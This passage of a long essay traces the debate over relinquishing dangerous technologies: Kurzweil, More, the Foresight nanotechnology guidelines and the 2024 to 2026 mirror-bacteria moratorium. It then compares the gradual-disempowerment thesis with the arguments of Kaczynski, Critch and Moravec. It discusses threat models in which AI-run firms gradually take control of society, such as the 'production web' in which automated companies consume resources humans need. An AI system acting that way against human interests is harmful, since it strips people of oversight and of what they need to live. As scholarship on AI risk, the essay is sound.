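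This causes a problem for Kurzweil's own remedy, because fine-grained relinquishment is impossible if nobody can separate the dangerous parts of a field from the useful ones. His position makes sense only if danger and benefit are entangled in whole fields but not in particular designs. That is often true, as in virology, which doctors need even though they have no use for a smallpox virus that defeats the vaccine.

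He also warned that a broad ban would drive research underground, leaving terrorists with a monopoly on deadly skills. Hidden research would probably be slower, as it was in the Soviet weapons programme. A banned field would also lose its journals, suppliers and students. But researchers working on defences would lose them too, so a ban might delay an attack but leave people less prepared for it.

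Kurzweil gave two examples of designs to give up: artificial devices that could copy themselves in a natural environment, and replicators that carried their own instructions for copying. In what Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture, each machine would have to receive its instructions from a secure central computer, so people could halt all copying by turning off the transmitter. Bacteria carry their instructions in their DNA, so nobody can stop them this way.

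Kurzweil did not expect these limits to be enough. He also wanted regulators, specialised defences and computer-assisted police surveillance, and pointed out that intelligence agencies already used computers to pick out words in telephone calls. His alternative would therefore also reduce people's privacy somewhat, but it would leave them free to do much more research.

### Computer viruses as a test of the defences

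As evidence that defences could work, Kurzweil cited the computer virus, an artificial replicator that had not existed a few decades earlier. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers had developed a kind of immune system, and he put the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He expected the objection that computer viruses do not kill, but argued that this strengthened his case, because more people are willing to write viruses that seem harmless, and people respond to them far less intensely than they would to a deadly replicator.

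His estimate of the damage has held up fairly well. The worst outbreak since then was probably NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in June 2017 and which spread around the world within hours. It caused about $10 billion in damage. If computers contributed a tenth of that year's world output of roughly $80 trillion, that was a little over 0.1% of their contribution.

But that figure depends on people being able to repair what a computer virus destroys, and deaths from an engineered disease can't be reversed. The shipping company Maersk lost almost its entire network to NotPetya, but rebuilt it with the help of the one surviving copy of a crucial database, which was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline.

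Defenders also need more time to respond to a disease. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, while the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. Governments now aim to cut that to a hundred days. If cases doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in a hundred days, turning one case into 8.6 billion. Growth would slow long before that as the virus ran out of people to infect, but the vaccine would still arrive after most of the harm. More effort alone would not remove the delay, because testing a vaccine on people takes time.

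Even a prompt patch does not protect people who fail to install it. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, two months after Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread with a tool that the US National Security Agency had made and somebody had stolen and published. The Americans had done the difficult work and their enemies copied it, which was the danger Joy saw in leading a weapons race.

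### More, Gilder and Vigilante

The philosopher Max More rejected relinquishment more completely than Kurzweil did. More led the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that Joy's remedy was unworkable and unethical.

Max More argued that relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered wealth, cures and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so they could hardly stop every company and hidden group from working on something less visible. He thought relinquishment was a utopian fantasy unless it was enforced, and that enforcing it would create a "frightening dystopia". He also criticized Bill Joy for not admitting that past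 limits on knowledge had included burning books and putting science under state control.

Max More also thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because responsible people would obey it and the technology would pass to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to speed up their research so that they would have the best defences.

The nuclear example is less one-sided than More suggested. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built several bombs and then dismantled them. The American decision of 1969 is also a counterexample to his claim that giving something up unilaterally amounts to disarmament, though only because the United States had other weapons.

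More objected on ethical grounds that Joy counted the lives a ban might save but ignored the lives that would be lost because of it. He compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's wager, in which believing in God requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward, so even a small chance that God exists makes belief the best bet. Relinquishment looks just as attractive if it requires little sacrifice and greatly reduces the risk of extinction, but More denied both conditions. Billions of people were suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and he called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people ignored because they die one at a time.

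This disagreement depends on how much a ban would change the risk of extinction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving up these fields for ten years would lead to 10 million more deaths a year, or 100 million in all. With six billion people alive, the ban would save more lives than it took if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1.7 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Bill Joy, who cited estimates of 30% or more for the total risk, could easily believe in a reduction of that size. Max More thought that a worldwide ban had practically no chance of success and that a partial one would raise the risk, so in his view no number of lives at stake could justify a ban.

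More added that he would not necessarily favour a ban even if it improved humanity's odds, because he valued progress and the search for knowledge above mere survival. Most people who accept the rest of his argument could do so without going that far. He did accept that people might voluntarily give up an inherently dangerous method when a safer one was available, which is close to Kurzweil's position.

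George Gilder, whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together, doubted the dangers themselves. He and the writer Richard Vigilante attacked Joy's essay in 2001 in *The American Spectator*, a conservative magazine, under the title "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!" Kurzweil replied that he also disliked relinquishment but did not share their confidence that there was little to fear. He argued that the tools used to cure diseases could also be used to create them. He had already remarked in *Promise and Peril* that he often ended up defending Joy against sceptics, who he thought wrongly assumed that technology would keep improving at its current pace.

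Nobody has built an assembler, so doubt has proved reasonable there, but it was a mistake in biology, where researchers reconstructed the 1918 flu virus only four years later.

### Rules for machines that nobody had built

Some nanotechnologists had begun to write down a narrow form of relinquishment before Joy's essay appeared. In February 1999 Drexler, Merkle and ten others met in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. Although Joy wanted to give up dangerous technologies, he attended a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, so that the riskiest projects would cost the most. The Foresight Institute, which had sponsored the Monterey meeting, published version 3.7 of the guidelines that June.

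The central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The guidelines suggested that designers make a device depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would fail outside the laboratory. Designers could also use Merkle's broadcast architecture or set a date on which the device would stop working.

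The guidelines were also meant to keep replicators from evolving. When a bacterium makes a small mistake in copying its DNA, the new bacterium usually survives and occasionally does better than its parent. The guidelines called for developers to encrypt a replicator's instructions so that a single copying error would scramble all of them. A faulty copy would not work, so replicators could not gradually adapt to life outdoors.

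These rules were voluntary, and the group endorsed no treaty. It argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. In a field with 10,000 laboratories, that is one laboratory. This is a strong objection to relying on a ban, but that laboratory would ignore voluntary guidelines too. The guidelines are much better suited to preventing accidents among careful people.

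The group pointed to genetic engineering as a precedent. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced the pause with safety rules. The rules were mandatory only for researchers with government funding, but private laboratories also submitted their plans for review. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

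Nanotechnologists never had the same chance to learn from practice. Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) turned the rules into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5. He cited work by Freitas and Merkle that identified 137 design properties of replicators, each of which might offer a way to control them. He also admitted that open talk of long-term risks and regulation had made it harder to get the guidelines accepted. Nobody has built a replicator to which the main rules would apply, so there is little evidence of whether they would work.

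### Mirror bacteria

The closest real test of relinquishment came in biology, almost 25 years after Joy's essay. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, a property called chirality. All known life makes its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have every chiral molecule reversed. Evolution works in small steps, so it cannot reverse them all at once, but scientists might eventually build a mirror bacterium in a laboratory.

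In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that a mirror bacterium would work just like its ordinary twin if it had suitable food. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature and inside animals. Engineers might also enable a mirror bacterium to digest ordinary sugar.

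The danger is that other organisms would struggle to recognise or destroy a mirror bacterium. Immune systems depend on molecules that fit together, as a hand fits a glove. The body triggers some of its defences by cutting an invader's proteins into pieces and displaying them to immune cells, but in experiments mirror proteins resist cutting and often fail to prompt antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system clears away ordinary ones, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. The viruses that kill bacteria in nature could not infect them, and most natural antibiotics might not work either.

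Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror organisms would cause deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had begun as sceptics, and they stressed that their analysis was uncertain. That uncertainty will be hard to reduce much, because the most direct experiment would require an organism they did not want anyone to build. They proposed studying how immune systems react to isolated mirror molecules instead.

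Several of these scientists were giving up their own plans. The group included recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to design and build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had been working towards such cells. She told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list the steps to making one and that none required a breakthrough that might never come.

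The group rejected the safeguards on which the Foresight guidelines relied. Biologists can already make bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, like the artificial vitamins the nanotechnologists suggested. But bacteria might evolve a way around this dependence, someone might make a mistake, and anyone who had a safe mirror bacterium could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics and mirror viruses might protect some people and crops, but nobody could spread them throughout the living world. Joy had rejected shields in similar terms, but with much less argument.

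They therefore wanted to stop the work at an earlier stage. They recommended that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. They asked for no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Their proposal is narrow, like Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, and would leave nearly all biological research unaffected, but within that scope it is as strict as anything Joy proposed.

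### What followed the warning

In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement at Asilomar that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two members of the original group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. They still called for lasting policies, because scientists' restraint would not stop a terrorist.

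Those policies have been slow to arrive. According to a summary in Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), RAND researchers concluded in August 2026 that people recognised mirror biology as a problem for governments but were making no concerted effort to govern it. That November, Glickstein (2026) was still explaining the basic science to officials in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, and estimated that the technology was ten to thirty years away.

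Scientists have disagreed about where to draw the line. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief quoted by the United Nations University, judged the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. A mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins, falls between the two. It could make mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes a similar worry about biologists who are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, since their methods might work just as well with mirror parts. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of a framework meant to cover every danger.

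Any such line would be easier to enforce if people could detect mirror organisms. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports on a workshop where scientists raised the question of detection. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) reported in November that detection may now be possible. Detection would help people notice a breach, though perhaps only after the bacteria had escaped.

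### Why biologists agreed so readily

The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria lost very little. The main practical reason for making them was to produce mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. No company had a product to withdraw. The bacteria would have been useless as a weapon because they might kill the people and crops of the country that used them. The few scientists pursuing the goal knew one another's work, and since they were at least ten years from success, nobody stood to lose a race by stopping.

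Their agreement is a real success because it shows that scientists will sometimes give up a goal they care about over a danger nobody has yet seen, something More thought hopeless on a world scale. But it was an easy test, and it doesn't show that they would do the same once a mirror cell was within reach and somebody could profit from it. The flu researchers who paused their experiments in 2012 believed the work was useful, and they resumed it after a year.

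AI developers are in almost the opposite position, already having enormous revenues, more than a billion users and rivals close behind them. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and that they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. An order against five American companies would not stop developers in China.

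Anthropic once promised to pause under certain conditions even if its competitors did not. It dropped these commitments in February 2026, as The Next Web reported in November. More and Kurzweil would have expected this, since both thought that anyone who held back alone would lose to those who did not.

AI is easier to restrain than mirror bacteria in one respect. Training the largest models requires huge data centres, which inspectors could find far more easily than a laboratory bench. The obstacle is that developers would have to give up something valuable that has no substitute.

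In most cases where people kept a promise to give up a technology or line of research, having a substitute helped. The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological weapons, and chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror cells. Manufacturers accepted the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals partly because they could develop replacements. It has also helped to ban something specific and recognisable. The biologists of 1974 named the kinds of experiment they would stop, and they stopped only for months.

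The remaining problem is cheating. The United States was better off without biological weapons even though the Soviet Union kept making them, but an agreement on mirror bacteria could fail completely after a single breach. Adamala and colleagues responded by trying to keep the work difficult, so that anyone who attempted it would face several expensive and time-consuming steps. That protection would disappear if knowledge alone became enough, as Joy feared, so his proposal to give up the research is most likely to work while that is not yet true.

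## The drift argument beside today's structural risk arguments

Biologists could agree to give up mirror bacteria because they could name exactly what nobody should build. With dependence on machines there is no one thing to give up, because it would grow out of millions of separate decisions by firms, offices and households to let a machine do something a person used to do, and most of those decisions would be harmless or useful. Kaczynski made this argument in 1995. Since 2019 several researchers on AI risk have made similar arguments, and the fullest appeared in January 2025.

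### Six claims about why societies serve people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four other researchers called their thesis gradual disempowerment. Writers on AI catastrophe had mostly imagined a sudden loss of control, in which AI systems outwit people or betray them together. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and his co-authors argued that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improved in small steps and no AI system tried to seize power. They made six claims:

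1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways. They steer explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
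5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to survive.

The argument depends most on the second claim. A factory owner who cares only about profit still has to pay wages and keep the place safe enough that people turn up. A dictator needs soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow told special forces to seize the Russian parliament building, the officers held back, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines that simply obeyed would have removed that obstacle. Kulveit and his co-authors call this protection implicit alignment, and they think people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. ("Alignment" usually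 means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users want. Here it means that a whole society does roughly what its people want.)

A website that earns money by holding people's attention illustrates the fourth claim. Its staff may hold back from making it addictive because they have qualms or because their own children use it. A program that designs the site for maximum attention has no such restraint unless somebody gives it a rule with the same effect.

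People could lose their influence without anyone wanting that result. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) called the loss effectively irreversible in *Position*, the version of their paper they presented at a machine learning conference that July. The loss could also be fast, since "gradual" only distinguishes it from an overnight takeover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the thesis in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, mentions an estimate of five to ten years and suspects that people could pass the point of no return sooner.

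### Three earlier versions

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk from AI in 2019. People usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. For example, if better sensors and data analysis let two nuclear powers find each other's hidden missiles, each would fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and might be tempted to strike first, even if every machine worked properly and nobody misused one.

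The same year, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published an essay called "What failure looks like". He worried that AI would help people get what they can measure instead of what they value, according to a summary in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022). For instance, a police force might use AI to lower the number of reported crimes, and the easiest way could be to discourage victims from reporting them. Such failures might be very hard or impossible to correct if people noticed them only after AI had become essential to running society. Christiano's argument requires only that machine decisions score better on chosen measures, which is a weaker premise than Kaczynski's assumption that they would bring better results.

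Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sorted AI's possible harms to society into six types in *TASRA* (2023). The first is harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible, and they illustrated it with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that does their managers' work. The fully automated ones close deals faster, so they prefer to trade with one another, and before long they are mining, manufacturing and shipping mostly for one another. By the time people realise that these companies are not protecting human life, the companies' facilities are everywhere and supply basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The machines then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, none of which they need.

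Critch later estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, on top of the other risks from AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes this estimate. The figure is a personal judgment, and neither the story nor the 2025 thesis provides a way to calculate it.

### Kaczynski's argument clause by clause

Kaczynski's paragraphs 173 and 174 contain five ideas that have counterparts in the thesis of 2025.

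| Idea | Kaczynski, 1995 | Gradual disempowerment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No seizure of power | People do not hand over power on purpose, and machines do not take it on purpose | People lose influence even if no AI systems conspire or seek power |
| Delegation for better results | People let machines decide because machine decisions bring better results | Organisations replace people with machines that compete better, and those that refuse lose to those that do not |
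| Complexity beyond human grasp | The decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make | Law, government and science may become too hard for people to follow, but the argument does not depend on this |
| Irreversibility | Turning the machines off would amount to suicide | People lose the economic, political and cultural influence they would need to change course |
| A superfluous population | If an elite keeps control of the machines, it no longer needs anyone else | Companies and governments no longer need people, and those nominally in charge may lose influence too |

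The two arguments are very close in the first two rows, but the reasoning changes in the last two. Kaczynski treated dependence and superfluity as separate cases, but Kulveit and his co-authors join them into one process. In their account, people become unnecessary, so nobody has to listen to them, and they therefore cannot stop the next delegation.

This addresses a weakness in Kaczynski's version. In the earlier example of a country that hands 35 kinds of decision to machines, people could go back as long as they kept up their old skills. On the 2025 account, people would also have to overcome the companies and officials who gained from the machines, and workers whom nobody needs would gain nothing by striking.

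### What the newer argument adds

The idea of implicit alignment is missing from the passage on drift, but Kaczynski's later book had already claimed that governments and companies look after people because they need them, and would stop once they no longer did. Kulveit and his co-authors later extended the point from work to the state and to culture, where people now write the songs, news and jokes that shape what other people want.

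Kulveit and his co-authors also compare this future to what political scientists call rentier states, countries whose governments live mainly on income from oil or minerals. A government that taxes wages has reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content, while one that sells oil can manage without their work. Kulveit and his co-authors expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have similarly little reason to ensure that its citizens are represented.

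The Gulf monarchies fit the political half of this comparison, because no election can remove their rulers, but they fit the economic half badly, because their governments give citizens free health care, subsidised housing and public jobs. So the comparison supports a fear of losing political influence much better than a fear of destitution. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and it has saved much of the money in a public fund. Its case suggests that strong institutions can survive such an income if they exist before the money arrives.

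Gulf rulers also have to consider that their subjects might revolt. Mowshowitz thought the 2025 paper gave this too little attention. In his view, ordinary people have influence more because they can strike, rebel or stay away from work than because they pay taxes, and AI would remove that threat along with their jobs. If he is right, the generosity of today's oil states is poor evidence of how an automated state would behave.

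A third addition is the claim that failing systems weaken one another. People might hope to use the state to protect themselves from the economy, perhaps with a law reserving certain jobs for humans. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the money and the motive to lobby against the law and persuade voters that it was foolish, and each success would make them richer. But influence can also run the other way. These systems serve people fairly well now, so a government that still works could correct an economy that is failing people, as governments did when they banned child labour. The 2025 argument holds only if the harmful influence is stronger, and it relies on competition to show that.

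Kulveit and his co-authors proposed measuring how much influence people were losing, which Kaczynski never tried to do. Others have since looked for early signs of this loss in people's conversations with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects these signs to the larger thesis through an intermediate stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If these teams' work stopped reflecting what their human members valued, the drift would begin well before any machine worked by itself.

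### What it leaves out

Kaczynski hated the prospect of a comfortable life under machines because it would be neither free nor purposeful. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" is mostly about whether people can get what they want. Kaczynski would have said that someone with a good income, a vote that counts and nothing useful to do had been reduced to a domestic animal, but "Gradual Disempowerment" gives little reason to call that person disempowered.

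Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) keeps more of the older concern. Krook expects people to leave decisions to AI until deciding for themselves seems irrational, because they would do worse than the AI. He also expects them to lose the ability to think critically as they stop using it. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives someone else control of an adult's affairs. A person under conservatorship may be well looked after, but Krook, like Kaczynski, objects that someone else is running that person's life.

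The other omission is Kaczynski's contempt for reform. Kulveit and his co-authors suggested taxing AI revenue and paying the money to people, requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They admitted that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Mowshowitz doubted that even these measures would hold. A human overseer who knows that the machine decides better, and who slows everything down by arguing with it, is likely to lose the job. Kaczynski would have agreed and concluded that only revolution was left, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors see the lack of a plan as a reason to do more research.

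### Moravec's robots and the price of necessities

Joy quoted another version of the argument from Hans Moravec's *Robot*. Ten million years ago, Moravec wrote, the sea separated South America, where marsupials lived, from North America. When the isthmus of Panama rose, species from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people would die because they could not afford what they needed to live.

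The word "incidentally" makes this a structural argument. The robots have no quarrel with people and are only bidding against each other.

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In an invented example, people earn 90 units a year and AI-run firms earn 10. Human income grows by 2% a year and the firms' income by 20%. After twenty years people earn about 134 units and the firms about 383. People earn nearly 50% more than they did, but their share of all income has fallen from 90% to 26%, which is relative disempowerment. If food, housing and energy took a fifth of people's income at the start, and their price rose by 10% a year because the firms wanted the same land and electricity, these necessities would cost people everything they earned after about 21 years. This would be absolute disempowerment, the outcome Moravec described.

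The second outcome does not follow from the first. People own nearly all the world's land today, so rising land prices would enrich those who kept theirs. The outcome Moravec describes would threaten people who own little, and would threaten landowners only if they lost their property too. In the notes to a 2002 paper on human extinction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between an outcompeted group whose share keeps shrinking and one whose possessions shrink until it dies out. He wrote that nearly perfect enforcement of property rights would limit the loss to the first kind. English landowners suffered that milder loss. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites them as a group that lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite a strong starting position, but few of them starved.

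Moravec expected government to provide "some breathing room" by taxing the robot industries and supporting people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. In the example above, a 10% tax on the firms' income after twenty years would raise people's income by more than a quarter, so there would be enough money to support them. But the rentier-state comparison casts doubt on whether a government that no longer needed its people would keep collecting the tax for them. The 2025 thesis is darker than Moravec's in this respect, because government support was the one protection he offered.

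### Whether anyone borrowed from Kaczynski

Close resemblance does not show that later writers took the idea from Kaczynski or Joy. The related-work section of *Gradual Disempowerment* starts from Bostrom's 2002 paper, and its reference list includes nothing by Kaczynski, Joy or Moravec. *TASRA*'s short history of warnings about AI begins with Samuel Butler in 1863, continues through Karel Čapek, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, and then moves to this century without mentioning Kaczynski or Joy.

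Bostrom did cite Joy. He wrote in a note that the controversy over the *Wired* essay had drawn attention to some of the dangers he was discussing, and his references include Moravec's *Robot*. Joy therefore has a slight link, through Bostrom, to the work published in 2025. That link is the general subject of human extinction, and there is no sign that Bostrom passed on the argument about dependence.

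Other works quote Kaczynski openly. A footnote in *Man and Machine* (2013), an essay on trust in AI, quotes his sentences on complexity and cites Joy's article as their source. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, quotes the passage at length in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

The hardest case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They predict that people will leave "more and more critical decisions" to AI as the economy grows "more and more complex", until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. They attribute this to "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that leave AI in "effective control". Kaczynski used the phrase "in effective control", and Joy wrote of "small, individually sensible advances". Schmidt was also a senior executive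 at Sun while Joy worked there. These similarities make some influence likely, perhaps at second hand, but don't prove it, because people describing the same process may well choose the same ordinary words.

A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, posted Kaczynski's passage with "AI" in place of "the machines" and asked who had written it. One reader gave a 61% chance to various AI thinkers, among them Turing and Marvin Minsky, and 39% to somebody else. Another was shocked to learn the answer. These are only a few comments on one forum, but they suggest that the source was little known. People who followed the subject could take the passage for the work of an AI researcher and had not learned the argument from Kaczynski. Both versions of the argument may descend from Butler, who had already written that people were becoming more subservient to machines day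 by day and would end up as the machines' equivalent of horses and dogs.

Some people think Kaczynski's authorship discredits the argument. When he died in 2023, the newsletter Pessimists Archive, which collects old fears about new technology, pointed out that his scenarios would sound familiar to anyone following the AI debate, and warned that taking them seriously was dangerous. It added that the mass unemployment he foresaw had not arrived in 28 years and that more people had jobs than ever. One reader replied that the ravings of the deranged are negligible evidence either way.

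The reader is right that Kaczynski's believing something is no reason to believe it. But his argument doesn't depend on trusting him, because its premises are true or false regardless of who wrote them. The employment record is relevant to his forecast that less capable machines would create a growing surplus of workers. It provides very little evidence for or against the drift argument, which starts with machines that do everything better than people, because nobody had built such machines by 2023.

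### Why a slow change may be no safer

Danny Hillis told Joy that people would get used to gradual changes, but he was talking about merging with robots, so it would be unfair to treat his remark as a reply to Kaczynski. The remark does express a common and often sensible feeling that gradual change is less worrying, because it gives people time to notice a mistake, argue about it and correct it.

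That works as long as people's ability to correct mistakes stays roughly constant. In the drift argument, it declines along with everything else. Getting used to each step can also prevent people from objecting to any of them. Suppose people lose 3% of their remaining influence every year and protest only when they lose more than 5% in a single year. They never protest, and after thirty years they have 40% left. A sudden loss of 60% would have made them protest while they could still do something about it.

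Brown and Duguid trusted institutions such as regulators, courts, professional bodies and protest movements to notice dangers and restrain technology. These institutions consisted of people who could object, and the 2025 thesis implies that their restraint may weaken once machines do the work inside them. A safety agency that relies on AI to read applications written by AI may approve them faster without understanding them any better. Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme from a scientist who defected, and a laboratory staffed by machines would have no equivalent unless someone had designed the machines to report wrongdoing.

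Machines can also be effective restraints. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for fifteen minutes when the main share index falls by 7% early enough in the day, and traders cannot override the halt out of fear or greed. But people chose that threshold, can see whether it worked, and can change it. An institution's ability to restrain anyone after machines take over some of its work depends on people outside it still being able to choose its rules, see whether they work, and change them.

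### Whether AI advisers would warn people

The most discussed objection to the 2025 thesis is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would help people avoid losing power. If developers learn to make such systems, shareholders, voters and ministers could ask their AI advisers whether a proposed change would leave them powerless, and reject it if the answer was yes. Each would have a selfish reason to ask, so they would not need to be public-spirited or to cooperate.

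Defenders of the thesis gave two replies. They argued that leaders have less freedom than this assumes, since a chief executive or prime minister often serves the institution more than the institution serves its leader. Formal power can also outlast real power, as it has for the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes that he cannot spend. (A critic objected that English kings did not lose their power in a quiet drift. Parliament's army defeated Charles I and had him beheaded.)

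The other reply is that competition favors groups that don't insist on human control. In a simple case, two groups each have their own AI. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other does the same but insists that its human members stay in charge. The first group accepts fewer constraints, so it should win, and its people will no longer be running it. Critics answered that the cautious group could let its AI do all the competing and keep only the right to decide how to use the gains, which would put it at almost no disadvantage.

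The two sides disagree here about whether keeping humans in control sets a group back once or slows it every year. If the cautious group loses 10% of its resources once, while it makes sure that its AI is trustworthy, it stays at 90% of its rival's size for ever. If it instead has to grow 1% more slowly every year, it falls to about 61% after fifty years and goes on falling. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The first is more likely if people need to check an AI system only once, and the second if they have to check it again after every improvement.

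Even if the critics are right, very few people may keep control. Some critics accept that most humans could lose their jobs and influence while a few owners and officials, advised by loyal AI, kept theirs. Kaczynski described such an elite in paragraph 174.

Tom Davidson, who studies the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power, made a broader case against the thesis in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guessed that gradual disempowerment was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He argued that people could respond to its problems as they emerged, and he denied that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. In his view, humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might be better on every count, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

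His point about handing over is a fair criticism of anyone who counts all delegation as loss, but it depends on people being able to recognise an AI that deserves their trust. His point about responding in time has the same weakness as Hillis's remark. Mowshowitz liked the idea of asking a trustworthy AI how to prevent disempowerment, but only as a fallback, because people might take irreversible steps before they asked. Experts' estimates differ widely. In August 2025 David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, estimated a 70 to 80% chance, counting all causes, that humanity would lose much of what it values by 2100.

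### Control, revolt and dependence without disempowerment

The economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control. He also doubted that AI systems would collude against people, and expected them to check and balance one another as rival countries and companies do. Mowshowitz answered that the thesis needs no collusion, because competition among AI systems is itself what pushes people aside, and that rivalry among humans has never protected monkeys. On control, he replied that nobody steered history, but that every powerful organisation had needed human cooperation, which kept events within limits people could bear. The reply about control is the better one, because it concedes Cowen's point and explains why losing such loose control would still matter.

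In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) made a different, sociological criticism of the 2025 thesis, which he said describes a society sliding towards catastrophe almost without opposition. In the thesis's feedback loops, each harm makes the next one worse, and none provokes people to fight back. Jedlička expects anger over lost jobs and autonomy to produce movements against AI, opposed by a bloc of people whose living depends on AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

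Jedlička's historical examples include both failed and successful resistance. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the factories kept their machines. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. But they won because the studios could not make programmes without them, and the 2025 thesis is about what happens when employers can do without workers. His argument is therefore strongest for the coming years, while people still have leverage by refusing to work, and it gives them a reason to act early.

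*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions whether dependence is the right thing to fear. It argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The earlier example of the town waterworks fits this view if the residents care about clean water and not about who turns the valves.

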